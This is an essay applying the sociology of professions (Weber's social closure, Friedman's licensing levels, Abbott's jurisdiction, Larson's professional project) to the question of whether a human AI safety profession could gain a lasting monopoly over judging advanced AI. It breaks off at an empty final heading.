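# Professional Jurisdiction and Social Closure: How Expert Occupations Gain and Lose Monopolies, and What This Means for AI Safety

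## What it means for an occupation to hold a monopoly on expertise

An occupation holds a monopoly on expertise when only its members may do a certain kind of work, and they decide who may join and whether the work is good enough. Doctors and lawyers are familiar examples. Sociologists have studied such monopolies since the 1930s as part of the sociology of the professions, and economists study much the same thing under the name occupational licensing. *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, by Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, defines professionalism as a way of organising a labour market in which the members of an occupation, rather than its customers or employers, control how their work is defined, performed and evaluated. Control over evaluation is unusual because customers can judge a product like bread by tasting it, while patients mostly need another surgeon to tell them whether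 an operation was done well.

Advanced artificial intelligence raises the same problem. If only a few people can judge whether a system is safe, governments and the public will have to rely on them, which raises the question of what would stop those few from controlling the technology permanently. Outsiders who cannot judge the work will also struggle to judge a rival's claim to do it better, so the incumbents may end up deciding who can replace them. Stewardship is control, exercised on behalf of others, over decisions about advanced AI, such as whether a developer may train or release a system. An AI safety profession would be an occupation with recognised authority to judge whether advanced AI is safe enough. A minister may hold stewardship with no expertise, and an expert may give advice that everyone ignores, but the worry is about a single group that has both stewardship and expertise.

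AI safety is not yet a licensed occupation, and no common examination, register or disciplinary board covers everyone who does it. They work in four kinds of organisation. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ staff to test the company's models and design safeguards. Outside evaluators, such as the American non-profit METR, run their own tests, usually with access that the developers grant. Auditors check whether a company follows its stated procedures or the law, and California's 2026 laws on AI audits provide for auditors whom the state designates as expert. Governments have technical bodies, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute.

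### Social closure

The general idea of social closure comes from the opening part of Max Weber's *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922. In *Open and Closed Relationships*, a section of the English translation, Weber (1947) calls a social relationship open if its rules let anyone take part who wants to and is in a position to do so. It is closed to the extent that the rules exclude certain people, limit their participation or attach conditions to it. Later sociologists took the term social closure from this passage and use it to mean a group's restriction of opportunities to its own members by some test of eligibility. Weber's list of tests includes qualifying examinations, probation, the purchase of a share, election by ballot and birth. He treated closure as a matter of degree, so an exclusive club is more closed than a theatre audience that has bought tickets.

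Groups also become more open or more closed over time. Weber observed that medieval guilds sometimes recruited widely, because having more members made their position secure, and at other times restricted membership to protect the value of what they already held. Openness in a young field is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once it has something to protect. This applies to AI safety, whose practitioners have had good reason to want more colleagues.

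Closure also works inside the group. Members may compete freely for the advantages the group monopolises, the group may ration them, or individuals may take permanent possession of them. Weber calls these appropriated advantages "rights", which in the extreme case the holder can bequeath or sell. A body of AI evaluators could be hard to join, yet its members' positions would be insecure if they had to compete for each appointment. Their stewardship would be permanent only if all or part of the group came to hold its authority as a right that no outsider could withdraw.

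Education has become the most common test for entry to a profession. Tholen (2016), in *Symbolic closure*, recalls Weber's remark that educational certificates now do what proof of noble ancestry once did. By "patenting" a course of study, a profession limits how many people can compete for its positions. *Boundary work and social closure*, a textbook chapter about the professions, lists registration, examinations, limits on training places, and long or complicated skill standards as methods of restricting entry.

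In *Marxism and Class Theory* (1979), the British sociologist Frank Parkin split Weber's idea of closure into two kinds. Exclusion works downwards, when a group protects its position by shutting out people below it. Established hairdressers exclude the woman who has cut her neighbours' hair for years when they support a rule that nobody may cut hair for money without a diploma from an approved school. Usurpation works upwards, when a group presses for a share of what a stronger group holds, as bus drivers do when they strike for a larger part of the company's income. Tholen notes that one group can do both at once. Nurses who campaign for the right to prescribe drugs press against doctors, and may also resist letting care assistants give injections.

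Parkin used the word "closure" for both exclusion and usurpation. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, reviewing *Marxism and Class Theory* in the London Review of Books, thought this a contradiction, because to close something is to restrict access to it and usurpation is an attack on restrictions. Cohen's larger complaint was that Parkin had the explanation backwards. Parkin identified a dominant class by its habit of excluding, whereas Cohen held that a class can exclude because it is already dominant. The objection about the word is easy to concede, and "usurpation" remains a useful name for pressure from below. The complaint about explanation has more force, since it raises the question of where an occupation gets the power to exclude.

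An occupation's monopoly on expertise rests largely on law. Raymond Murphy's *Social Closure* (1988) argues that some forms of closure are principal, such as legal title to private property in a capitalist society, while others, including many credential requirements, derive from them or depend on the setting they create. The state backs the principal forms. In Murphy's account, as summarised in *Weber and Social Closure* (Christian, 2019), it uses law and other means of control to determine who gets access to power, resources and opportunities. A diploma excludes people only if it is required. An employer can require it, but a statute that makes working without it an offence excludes people far more completely.

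Mackert (2021), in *Social Life as Collective Struggle*, takes up the sociologist Heinz Steinert's comparison between land and professional licences. A landowner monopolises a resource that already exists, whereas a professional licence has no value until practitioners form an association and the state protects it. An occupation therefore cannot hold a monopoly until its members organise and a government backs them. Mackert's main criticism of closure theory is that Weber, Parkin and Murphy took the organising for granted. They assumed that people in the same position would act together, but he argues that such people first have to draw a boundary around themselves, and that many groups fail to. AI safety workers have no agreed boundary and their employers have conflicting interests, so at present they are neither organised nor backed by a government.

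The law also treats the two directions of closure differently. Parkin pointed out that strikes and pickets have an uneasy relationship with the law, and that governments keep redrawing the line between lawful and unlawful protest. An occupation whose monopoly is backed by statute can ask the courts to enforce it.

Practitioners do not always take the initiative, either. Muzio and colleagues warn that the picture of a profession as an independent body pursuing its own strategy comes from British and American history. In France the state kept knowledge-based services within its own sphere, and in China even doctors are still in effect state functionaries. An AI safety profession could likewise grow out of a government institute, even if no association of practitioners ever campaigned for it.

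### Registration, certification and licensure

Laws that protect an occupation differ greatly in what they forbid outsiders to do. The economist Milton Friedman distinguished three levels of control in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Suppose a woman has taught herself to audit AI systems and wants to compete with established auditors.

Under registration, a practitioner must put her name on an official list, and perhaps pay a fee, before she takes clients. Nobody can refuse to list her. The law forbids only unlisted work, so registration helps the authorities find her if something goes wrong but does little to protect other practitioners from competition.

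Under certification, an agency tests people and awards a title to those who pass. People who lack the title may still do the same work for any willing client, as long as they do not use the title. Friedman's example was accountancy. In most American states, anybody could practise as an accountant, but only those who had passed the test could call themselves certified public accountants.

Under licensure, a practitioner may not do the work at all without permission from a recognised authority, and she risks a fine or prison if she tries, even if her client knows she has no licence and wants to hire her anyway. Certification differs from licensure because it informs clients but leaves them the choice, so they can decide that a certificate is not worth the extra money.

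If a law requires every AI developer to buy an annual audit and accepts only audits signed by holders of a certain title, certification has become licensure for that work, whatever the statute calls it. Approval of an organisation or school, rather than a person, is usually called accreditation. This distinction matters in auditing, where clients generally hire firms.

Friedman thought the case for state control grew weaker as the control grew stronger. Registration might help the police trace fraud. Certification was harder to justify, since private bodies could test people and sell their seal of approval without government help. He regarded licensure as the hardest to defend, though he allowed one serious argument for it, that an incompetent doctor may start an epidemic and so harm people who never chose him. Economists call this kind of harm a neighbourhood effect. He doubted that this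 argument explained most of the licences that American states issued.

In AI, however, Friedman's exception looks more like the normal case. A developer that hires a careless evaluator endangers many people who had no part in the choice, and the developer may even prefer a careless one. Letting clients choose freely protects the public only if the clients themselves suffer the consequences of choosing badly. A strong argument against licensing hairdressers is therefore weaker against licensing AI auditors, though this does not settle who should issue the licences.

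### Two readings of a professional monopoly

Why do such restrictions exist? Scholars have given two broad answers, and they disagree about whom the restriction serves.

On the protective reading, restricting who may practise makes up for the client's ignorance. Kenneth Arrow's *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) is the classic version. A patient cannot try out an operation before buying it and often cannot tell afterwards whether the treatment worked or the illness passed by itself. The doctor knows much more than the patient, and both are aware of it. An ordinary market works badly here because buyers cannot reward good work they cannot recognise. Arrow argued that other institutions tend to develop to fill the gap, including entry requirements and the expectation that a doctor will put the patient's welfare ahead of profit. He thought the state could license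 an occupation, certify it or do nothing, depending on how hard it was for customers to choose unaided and how serious their mistakes would be. He also granted that medicine's entry rules removed cheaper grades of care from the market.

Sociologists concerned with social order reached a similar position. According to Muzio and colleagues, Talcott Parsons held that monopoly and self-regulation were necessary features of professions and served the public interest. T. H. Marshall wrote in 1939 that the professional "is paid in order that he may work", rather than working in order to be paid.

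On the self-interest reading, restricting entry raises the income and standing of existing practitioners. Friedman's main evidence was that plumbers regularly lobby for the licensing of plumbers, while customers who have suffered from bad plumbing rarely do. He explained that a licence is worth a great deal to each practitioner and costs each customer only a little. He also recalled a meeting where a colleague compared strict bar admission to letting the car industry ban every model below the standard of a Cadillac. An audience member approved of the comparison and replied that the country could afford only Cadillac lawyers. Friedman doubted that higher entry standards improve service overall, because people who are priced out get worse service or none.

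The sociologist Magali Larson described the professions' organised pursuit of markets and status in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977). *The conquest of official privilege* credits her with showing how nineteenth-century doctors used educational credentials to restrict entry. Randall Collins went further in 1979, arguing, in Tholen's summary, that managers and professionals learn their real skills on the job and that schooling contributes little to them.

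Motives will not decide between the readings, because they are usually mixed. Weber listed both maintaining quality and the scarcity of chances to earn among the principal motives for closure, and he added that concern for quality usually comes with concern for scarce advantages. Guild masters could sincerely want both good cloth and high prices. The form of a practice does not settle much either. Large law and accountancy firms commonly promote junior staff within a set time or dismiss them. Muzio and colleagues point out that one school of thought sees this as a way to find the most able, while another sees it as a way for partners to extract more work.

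The effects of licensing are more informative, but higher fees alone do not distinguish Arrow's reading from Friedman's, because better work also costs more. The amount of work that clients buy is a better test. If a licence mainly reassures people who could not tell good practitioners from bad, as Arrow argues, more of them should be willing to buy, and the volume of work should hold steady or grow as the price rises. If it mainly keeps competitors out, as Friedman argues, volume should fall. Measured quality is also evidence, provided that researchers count the people who went without the service. The evidence would favour Arrow if licensed practitioners got better results than unlicensed ones in the same town on tasks that clients cannot judge, and Friedman if fees rose but results stayed the same.

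The details of the rules are also evidence of whether they protect clients or serve the occupation's own interests. An occupation that wants to protect clients from incompetence has reason to test its existing members as well as newcomers, so a law that exempts everyone already in practice supports the self-interest reading. So does an entry requirement unrelated to the work, such as the loyalty oaths that some American states demanded of licence applicants in the 1950s. Discipline fits the protective reading when a board mostly pursues members for incompetent work, but not when it mostly pursues them for advertising or cutting prices.

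These tests are hard to apply to AI safety. The failures that matter most are rare and may never have happened before, so a good evaluator and a bad one could have identical records for years. Clients, regulators and researchers would then lack the outcome data that might show whether a restriction did more good than harm. Medicine and accountancy have much longer records of outcomes that can be counted, such as deaths and false accounts.

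## How occupations win control of a kind of work: Abbott's theory of jurisdiction

Arrow and Friedman disagreed about whom a licence serves, but both concentrated on one occupation and its customers. The American sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), gave more attention to neighbouring occupations that want the same work. Earlier sociologists had often described the growth of a profession as a series of steps, such as founding a school, forming an association, winning a licence and writing a code of ethics. Abbott objected that an occupation can take all these steps and still lose its work to someone else. He therefore studied what he called jurisdiction, the link between an occupation and the work it controls. Pharmacists, for example, have jurisdiction over dispensing medicines because doctors, patients and courts all accept that the job is theirs.

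### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

Abbott divided professional work into three acts: diagnosis, inference and treatment. Diagnosis means sorting a client's trouble into one of the problems that the profession recognises. Suppose a man tells his doctor that he has been tired for months. She asks about his sleep and weight, ignores his complaints about his boss, and suspects an underactive thyroid gland. Treatment is what she prescribes, in this case hormone tablets. Inference is the reasoning that takes her from diagnosis to treatment when the link between them is unclear. If a blood test confirms her suspicion, she needs little inference. If the test is normal, she has to weigh less likely causes, and may try a treatment to see whether he improves.

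An occupation has trouble keeping control of a task that needs too little inference, because anyone with the rule book can do it and an employer will be tempted to give it to a clerk or a machine. Cataloguing, for example, was once a specialist's skill, but it passed to clerical staff after librarians codified it, according to a 2019 review of *The System of Professions*.

Too much inference also endangers an occupation's claim to its work. If a marriage counsellor says that every couple is unique and cannot explain why she advised one couple to separate and another to stay together, outsiders cannot tell her judgement from guesswork. Her clients may trust her personally, but a court or an insurer has little reason to reserve the work for people with her training.

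Measurable results let a profession's members prove their worth, but they also let rivals prove that they do as well for less. Abbott thought clients have less reason to prefer one profession's treatment to another's when nobody can measure the results.

### How abstraction wins new work

A profession can survive losing routine tasks if it keeps finding new ones. Abbott thought it did so through abstraction, the general knowledge from which an occupation derives its methods. A mechanic may know exactly how to repair one make of engine, while an engineer who understands combustion can also work on an engine that nobody has built yet. Abbott did not think that a licence made beauticians a profession, or that a code of ethics made estate agents one. He reserved the word for occupations that use abstract knowledge to "annex new areas", a phrase quoted in the 2019 review.

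*The professions as an object of study*, a philosopher's essay on the book, repeats Abbott's list of problems that medicine had recently taken over: alcoholism, mental illness, hyperactivity in children and obesity. A minister may see heavy drinking as a sin, and a magistrate may see it as disorderly conduct. Doctors who call it a disease can diagnose and treat the same drinker, even before they have a cure. Abbott distinguished the objective side of a problem from its subjective side. Alcohol damages the liver however people describe heavy drinking, but whether the drinker is a sinner, an offender or a patient depends on which occupation's description people accept.

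Universities help an occupation win control of work because professors can connect its methods to science and reason, which the public already respects. They also train newcomers and develop new treatments. But a profession's theory can become too abstract. A consultant who says all trouble in companies comes from poor communication claims a great deal of work, but his theory gives clients no particular reason to hire him rather than a psychologist or an accountant.

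### Law, public opinion and the workplace

Occupations claim control of work in three arenas. In law, they ask legislatures and courts for exclusive rights to do certain work, use a title or receive certain payments. In public opinion, they try to persuade people that a problem is theirs to solve. In the workplace, they settle who does what, often without consulting outsiders.

The results can differ because each arena has its own audience. Legislators and the public think in terms of typical doctors and typical nurses, each with a fixed list of tasks. But on a busy hospital ward at night, an experienced nurse may know what to do before a new doctor does. Abbott observed that assistants pick up much of their superiors' knowledge on the job, and a short-staffed organisation has good reason to let them use it. English solicitors had a legal monopoly over several kinds of work, but they relied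 heavily on managing clerks, who were not solicitors. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), an article he wrote as he finished the book, Abbott cites an estimate of about 75,000 such clerks in 1939, or five for every solicitor.

Formal agreements between occupations can also have little effect on daily work. The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' body, reached agreements with collection agencies in 1937, trust companies in 1941 and accountants in 1944 about which work each would do. Earlier state-level agreements had not stopped bankers from doing as they liked, and Abbott thought these national agreements had little to do with what happened in the workplace.

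*Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History* (Nnona, 2006) uses Abbott's theory to explain a later contest between lawyers and accountants, which moved through several arenas. From the 1980s, the large accountancy firms tried to offer legal services through partnerships that included lawyers. They made the most progress in continental Europe, where the legal profession was more divided. American accountants could point to Europe as the future, which helped them in the arena of public opinion. The American Bar Association's model rules, however, barred lawyers from sharing fees with non-lawyers. In July 2000 its commission recommended changing the rule, but its House of Delegates refused. The Enron accounting scandal of 2001 damaged the accountants' credibility, and the bar authorities' interest in the change dwindled. Nnona traced the lawyers' weak position to how the two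 professions had responded to earlier changes, and thought it too simple to attribute such contests to scheming or lobbying.

### Settlements

Every profession wants full control of its work, but many have to accept less. Abbott called the resulting arrangements settlements and distinguished six.

| Settlement | Who controls what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction | One profession controls the work and keeps others out | Surgeons and major operations |
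| Subordination | One profession gives the orders and another carries them out | Doctors and hospital nurses |
| Division of labour | Professions of similar standing control different parts of a job | Architects and structural engineers |
| Intellectual jurisdiction | One profession controls the theory, and others practise | Psychiatrists, when psychologists and social workers also began to offer therapy |
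| Advisory jurisdiction | One profession controls the work, and another may interpret it or comment on it | Chaplains who help patients make sense of an illness |
| Division by type of client | Competing professions do similar work for different people | Psychiatrists for the rich, social workers for the poor |

Some of these settlements last longer than others. Subordination can last for generations, especially when the law backs it, but it creates a group of people who know the work and resent taking orders. Intellectual jurisdiction tends to be unstable, because people who have practised successfully for years see little reason to defer to another profession's theory. An advisory role may be all that a defeated profession has left, or a newcomer may use it to try to take over. Division by client often begins without any announcement, when there is more demand than the dominant profession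 can meet.

### Why one change leads to another

If one occupation's control of a kind of work excludes others, an occupation can expand only by taking work from another or finding work that nobody holds. Abbott concluded that professions form a system. A new technology, kind of organisation or body of knowledge disrupts one jurisdiction, and the occupation that loses work there looks for more elsewhere. The disturbance spreads until the occupations absorb it, perhaps by growing, splitting, taking on assistants or dying out.

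Nnona gives a hypothetical example from medicine in which high-energy beams replace the scalpel in delicate operations. Radiologists already handle such energy sources, so they could displace surgeons. If robots then delivered the beams, robotics engineers could displace the radiologists. The displaced surgeons would also have to look for other work, which might affect an occupation that has no connection with beams or robots.

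A chain can also start when a profession abandons a task. In the United States around 1900, the leading law firms had so much business from large companies that they could drop work they found inconvenient or socially awkward. The profession's lower ranks were crowded. The number of night law schools rose from 10 to 45 between 1890 and 1910, and many of the new lawyers were short of clients. Abbott expected such crowding to cause conflict with other occupations.

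To find out who lawyers' rivals were, Abbott collected complaints about unqualified people doing legal work in England between 1870 and 1940 and in New York and Pennsylvania between 1910 and 1950. American lawyers competed mainly with corporations, and English lawyers mainly with the state. He linked this difference to which large organisations developed first, big companies in the United States and government departments in England.

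Complaints are a reasonable guide to open conflict, but they miss work that an occupation loses without protest. In 1892 the president of the Law Society, the English solicitors' association, remarked that the merchants of the City of London had practically stopped taking their disputes to the High Court and preferred private arbitrators. Abbott found little sign that the lawyers had fought the arbitrators for this business.

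### How personal problems changed hands

Abbott's main example of a jurisdiction that passed from one occupation to another is "personal problems" in the United States. He used the term for unhappiness, anxiety, family quarrels and other troubles of ordinary life.

Between 1850 and 1875 no profession claimed these troubles as a distinct kind of problem. People took them to relatives, friends and, very often, their minister. The clergy held this work through public opinion and habit, without legal protection. Ministers diagnosed a spiritual or moral failing and treated it with prayer, consolation and advice. Their abstract knowledge was theology, which offered little explanation for problems such as insomnia.

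Neurologists began to claim such people after the Civil War. In 1881 one of them, George Beard, published *American Nervousness*, which blamed the strains of modern life for a loss of nervous energy, a condition he called neurasthenia. The merchant now had a physical complaint, and the treatments included rest, diet and electrical currents. In Abbott's terms, the neurologists used abstraction to redefine a problem that the clergy had left vague. The neurologists mostly saw people who could afford a specialist, so the first settlement in effect divided the work by type of client. They were weak on inference, because they could not show what was wrong with the nerves and gave much the same treatments to very different patients.

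Some of the clergy tried to recover the work. In 1906 two ministers at Emmanuel Church in Boston, Elwood Worcester and Samuel McComb, began to treat nervous complaints by talk and suggestion after doctors had examined the patients. They proposed to leave diagnosis to doctors and give the church much of the treatment. *Mental Healing and the Emmanuel Movement*, a review of the ministers' 1908 book, discussed their method both as a cure and as a propaganda movement for the Church. Many doctors wanted the treatment for their own profession, and the movement faded after a few years.

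Psychiatrists had meanwhile been running the asylums, which gave them full jurisdiction over the insane but very little contact with anyone else. In the early twentieth century many of them moved into clinics, courts, schools and the army, bringing a more general theory that mental illness was a failure to adjust to the circumstances of one's life. Under this theory, a quarrelsome marriage might be the beginning of a more serious disorder, which psychiatrists could claim to prevent. Neurologists, whose theory applied only when something was wrong with the nerves, kept strokes, epilepsy and other physical diseases.

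The psychiatrists could now explain almost any trouble, but they still needed a treatment. Sigmund Freud's psychoanalysis gave them one, along with a way to infer what was wrong from what a patient said. American psychoanalysts tried to reserve the technique for doctors, and in 1938 their national association resolved not to train anyone else. But psychiatrists also employed psychologists and social workers in their clinics, and these subordinates learned to conduct therapy. After the Second World War, when psychiatrists could not meet the demand, many of them began practising independently. Psychiatrists kept something like intellectual jurisdiction for a time, then lost much of that as well. A statute might have stopped this, but *Who Can Do Psychotherapy* reports that attempts to control the practice by law had little success, partly because the threatened groups lobbied against them and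 partly because the established professions could not agree on standards.

The clergy had by then given up their own account of the problem. From the 1920s some ministers trained in mental hospitals and learned to describe their parishioners' troubles in psychiatric language. Abbott called this a surrender, though the clergy gave up their ideas more than their work, since people continued to take their troubles to church. Pattison's *Problems and Possibilities of Interprofessional Cooperation* describes mental health professionals' interest in working with the clergy, who reached a large part of the community. The law also let ministers continue counselling. Griffith and Young discuss the case of Kenneth Nally, who killed himself while clergy were counselling him, and whose parents sued the church for negligence. In 1988 the Supreme Court of California decided for the church and declined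 to impose a therapist's duties on its counsellors.

The case fits the theory closely, but it is not an independent test. Abbott's doctoral research was on the rise of American psychiatry, and according to the 2019 review, he drew his general model from that work. The history of personal problems is good evidence that work can move between occupations in this way, but other cases are needed to show how often it does.

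### When an employer takes the work

One objection to Abbott is that he may have focused on the wrong kind of competitor. In the case of personal problems, every important competitor was an occupation with a theory. A company can compete differently. It owns the premises, sets the prices, chooses whom to hire, and can divide a job so that cheaper staff do most of it. Muzio and Kirkpatrick (2011), in *Professions and organizations*, argue that organisations offer professions both challenges and opportunities, and that some organisations create new forms of professionalism themselves.

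Clinics inside American shops are a useful test of Abbott's theory because their owners competed with doctors, perhaps the strongest profession. The first opened in a grocery store in Minnesota's Twin Cities in 2000, according to AJMC's *Retail Clinics Are Still Here. Now What?* (2017). A typical clinic has a couple of examination rooms, a nurse practitioner (a nurse with advanced training who can diagnose and treat common illnesses) and prominently displayed prices. It needs about 30 patients a day to break even on medical care alone. *Retail Clinics*, a report on how six states regulated them, counted more than 1,000 sites in 37 states. Patients could go on evenings and weekends without an appointment, and often paid less. Doctors' associations had reservations, and the American Academy of Pediatrics objected that the clinics would fragment children's care.

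Roman Galperin's *Organizational Powers* (Organization Science, 2020) treats retail medicine, meaning clinics in shops, as a contested innovation through which doctors lost part of their jurisdiction. Galperin tracks the clinics' spread using counts from MerchantMedicine.com, a firm that follows the industry. He documents the contest with official records, including a comment that Massachusetts family doctors submitted on a proposed regulation in 2007 and the 2005 minutes of a Rhode Island advisory committee on primary care. As the title suggests, his explanation gives a central place to the powers of organisations. Shops took some of the doctors' patients even though doctors had the licences, the prestige and the abstract knowledge.

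A defender of Abbott can reply that nurse practitioners, not the shops, treated the patients. Nurse practitioners are a rival occupation with their own training and licence, and they have long wanted to escape doctors' supervision. On this account, the retail chains provided a workplace in which a subordinate profession could improve its settlement. The chains also still had to design their business around doctors' legal privileges, because each state decides nurse practitioners' scope of practice, meaning the tasks they may perform and under whose supervision. *Scope-of-Practice Laws for Nurse Practitioners Limit Cost Savings* used insurance claims from 2004 to 2007 to compare the cost of care in states that let nurse practitioners work and prescribe independently with the cost elsewhere. It found that restrictive laws reduced what the clinics could save.

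The size and type of the loss also support Abbott's theory. According to AJMC, retail clinics get about one per cent as many visits as doctors' offices. They mostly treat minor complaints such as sore throats, where a quick test is often enough and little inference is needed. The theory suggests that doctors would lose such work first and mind losing it less than losing surgery.

Medical Xpress (2024) describes retailers that left primary care very quickly, soon after insisting they were in it for the long term, because shareholders would not accept the losses. A retailer can close a clinic that loses money, whereas a profession may defend its claim to unprofitable work for decades. This suggests that employers can take work without acquiring the lasting, recognised claim that Abbott meant by jurisdiction. The retailers' exit does not show that doctors won, because the retailers had seen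 an opportunity in the shortage of primary care doctors, and closing a clinic does not relieve that shortage.

The defender's last argument is that Abbott never ignored employers, since his own complaint data showed that corporations were the American lawyers' chief competitors. This answers the charge of oversight but somewhat weakens the theory. Abbott held that abstract knowledge lets professions survive competition, yet a bank that draws up wills for its customers competes mainly through capital, staff and convenience. If any organisation can count as a competitor, and any outcome as a settlement, it is hard to say what would prove Abbott wrong. The 2019 review makes the related criticism that the theory helps predict where occupations will clash but not who will win, because it has no formula for weighing the many factors involved.

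Abbott's theory explains who may claim a kind of work better than it explains who controls that work from day to day. In a retail clinic, control depends on who decides what the nurse does when a patient's symptoms do not fit the usual pattern. If she decides, or telephones a doctor who decides, a profession still controls the inference. If she has to follow a protocol that the company wrote and can change, the employer controls the part of the work that Abbott thought only a profession could hold, even though she is licensed. The same question of control arises for AI evaluators who work for the developers whose systems they test.

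## How knowledge is turned into income and standing: Larson's professional project

Doctors lost some sore-throat patients to shops but kept their high incomes and social standing. Abbott's theory explains the loss better than the incomes, because it is about who does which work. In *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), Magali Larson used the history of professions in England and the United States to explain how expert knowledge came to bring money and respect. She argued that the professions were responding to the spread of markets and also trying to raise their members' place in society.

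In *Professions Today* (2018), an article looking back on the book, Larson recalls that her research began with a failed attempt to unionise architects. They earned little and their employers could dismiss them overnight, yet they objected that joining a union would be "unprofessional". She followed their meetings for some months before deciding that the idea of a profession needed explaining first. Most of the sociology she then read listed what made professions special, such as their knowledge and concern for clients, but did not explain how they got that way.

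Larson argued that professions gained income and standing because their members organised to get them. She called this a professional project, to stress that actual reformers and practitioners led it. Muzio and Kirkpatrick summarise it as a systematic attempt to turn scarce cultural and technical resources into secure social and financial rewards. Credentials connect the resources to the rewards, because a patient cannot inspect what a doctor knows but can see a diploma, and a legislature can make the diploma a legal requirement. Larson (2014), in *Looking Back and a Little Forward*, describes credentials as proxies for expertise, which an occupation tries to convert into protected opportunities, status and privileges at work.

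### From a body of knowledge to a protected market

Suppose a dozen people in a town treat bad backs. One massages, another prescribes exercises, and a third sells a heated belt. As long as they disagree about what good treatment is, they cannot persuade anyone that they are better than the barber who also treats backs. They have to standardise their knowledge by agreeing on a method and finding a way to make colleagues accept it.

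The attempt can fail if rival camps are evenly matched. In the nineteenth century, orthodox doctors competed fiercely for patients against homeopaths, who treat illness with extremely diluted substances. Larson points out that the orthodox doctors won before they could show that their treatments worked better. They had effective techniques only after they accepted the discoveries of bacteriology. An occupation can therefore have an agreed body of knowledge before anyone knows whether its methods work.

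The knowledge also has to be formal enough to teach and examine. A back specialist whose skill is all in her hands can train an apprentice, but a school cannot teach that skill to hundreds of students or mark them by the same standard. Yet a method that fits on a printed card requires too little inference, in Abbott's terms, for specialists to keep control of it. An occupation is in the best position when students can learn its theory from books but can learn to apply it only through practice. Medical students attend lectures and then spend years on hospital wards, so apprenticeship survived as part of a formal course.

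Sociologists use the term "indetermination" for the part of an occupation's knowledge that cannot be written down as rules. Muzio and Kirkpatrick cite Michael Reed's argument that managers and administrators cannot use indetermination to protect their knowledge as doctors and lawyers can, so they rely on holding powerful positions inside organisations. An occupation's knowledge may also become less distinctive while the occupation is doing well. Armstrong argues in *Professional Knowledge and Social Mobility* that British management accountants, who prepare figures for a company's own managers, succeeded in rising as a group, but that the special features of their knowledge wore away in the process and their institute came to feel threatened.

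Once a profession has standardised its knowledge, it also has to standardise its practitioners, which Larson called "the production of producers". Someone who buys advice is buying a particular person's time, so the service is recognisable only if the people who sell it have had much the same training. Larson drew on the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who called labour a fictitious commodity because people sell it although nobody produced it for sale. Schools and examinations gradually replaced apprenticeship as the main way into the professions because they could produce practitioners whom the public would regard as interchangeable.

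This step needs schools that are willing to teach the subject, and universities were often unwelcoming to newer occupations. It also needs students, and people won't spend four years and a large sum on training if an untrained neighbour can charge the same fee, so the occupation has to offer recruits some advantage. Larson thought this was one reason why professional projects tended towards monopoly. On her account, an occupation may be unable to train people properly without some protection for those it trains, which complicates Friedman's picture of practitioners who simply want less competition.

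The group must then persuade the state and the public that nobody else is competent to do the work, a process Larson called the negotiation of cognitive exclusiveness. Clients cannot judge this themselves, for the reasons Arrow gave, so the group asks the state to guarantee its claim. It has to justify the request on grounds outside the market, such as public health or justice. The effort can fail if the government dislikes monopolies or if rivals have powerful allies. Success is weak evidence of competence. Larson cites the historian Matthew Ramsey's finding that a strong state could grant a medical profession privileges before the profession had shown any technical superiority.

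If all this succeeds, the group gains what Larson called a market shelter, where only people with its credential can compete. Its members also rise in society together, so that a grocer's son who qualifies as a doctor is respected as a doctor. They can lose this standing if schools award more diplomas than there are good positions, and Larson thinks this is happening to university teachers. Their credential still shows what they know, but it no longer reliably leads to a secure post.

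Larson's comparison of doctors with engineers shows how much an occupation's income and standing depend on its customers. Nineteenth-century engineers arguably had a better claim to scientific knowledge than doctors did. Demand for them far exceeded supply, and they understood the new machines better than anyone else. But they worked for large, powerful employers who could decide what they built and how much they earned. Doctors treated unorganised patients one at a time. Hospitals gave doctors a common base, people of every class needed treatment, and there was almost no limit to how much of it they might want.

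In this respect, people who test advanced AI systems are more like engineers than doctors, because a few large companies own most of the systems they need to test.

### Sincere service and useful service

Professionals talk so much about service partly because they need to give the state a reason from outside the market. A doctor who asks a legislature to ban her competitors has to appeal to something other than her own income. She might argue that unqualified people are killing patients, and she may well be right. Larson treated this talk as ideology, by which she meant a set of beliefs that makes an arrangement seem natural and fair, not a lie. A doctor who gets up at three in the morning to treat a patient who cannot pay is acting on the belief that need comes before money. When her association repeats that belief to legislators, it also helps protect her income, and her sincerity makes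 the argument more persuasive.

Larson traced these beliefs partly to older societies. Professionals inherited the aristocratic idea that high rank brings duties, along with a dislike of purely commercial motives and a sense that a community must look after its members. They also inherited the idea of a calling, which she took from Weber, meaning work that a person finds valuable in itself. In *Professions Today* she still defends this part of the book. She thinks professionals are distinguished more by caring about their work than by indifference to money. This is a more modest claim than T. H. Marshall's, and easier to believe, since people can love their work and still want to be paid well for it.

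Belief in merit also justified professional privilege. When everyone had to pass the same examination, those who passed seemed to have earned their position, even though only some families could afford the schooling. Larson accepts the sociologist Michael Schudson's point that professionalism could not have given society at large much ideological support before the 1950s, when higher education became the usual way to get ahead.

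Employers can also turn the ideal of service against professionals, as the architects' objection to a union suggests. Larson cites researchers of the 1990s who thought appeals to professionalism helped organisations control staff when budgets shrank and caseloads grew. A nurse who thinks of herself as a professional may finish her notes at home, unpaid, without anyone ordering her to. Larson no longer claims that professionalism spreads among such workers as a kind of false consciousness, a belief that hides their own interests from them. She also notes that American schoolteachers have gained more from their unions' political power than from their credentials.

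### Where Larson and Abbott part company

Larson studied one group at a time and asked what it did to win protection, whereas Abbott also studied its rivals. If doctors founded a medical school, Larson would look at how it trained and certified recruits, and Abbott would also ask whether it helped doctors take work from midwives. Studying only American psychiatrists' own efforts would have given little warning that they would lose so much of talking therapy.

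Abbott's and Larson's models give different predictions about whether an occupation with strong abstract knowledge, no serious rival and a few powerful customers will come to control its own work. Abbott's theory suggests that it will, because no other occupation is competing for the jurisdiction. Larson's model suggests that it will not, because the customers can set the terms. The history of engineering is close to this case, and it favours Larson. A follower of Abbott can reply that engineers did keep their jurisdiction over engineering and lacked only independence from their employers, which Abbott did not claim every profession would gain. That is a fair defence of his theory of jurisdiction, but control over who does the work is much less useful to a profession if the customer can overrule the result.

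### What the model leaves out

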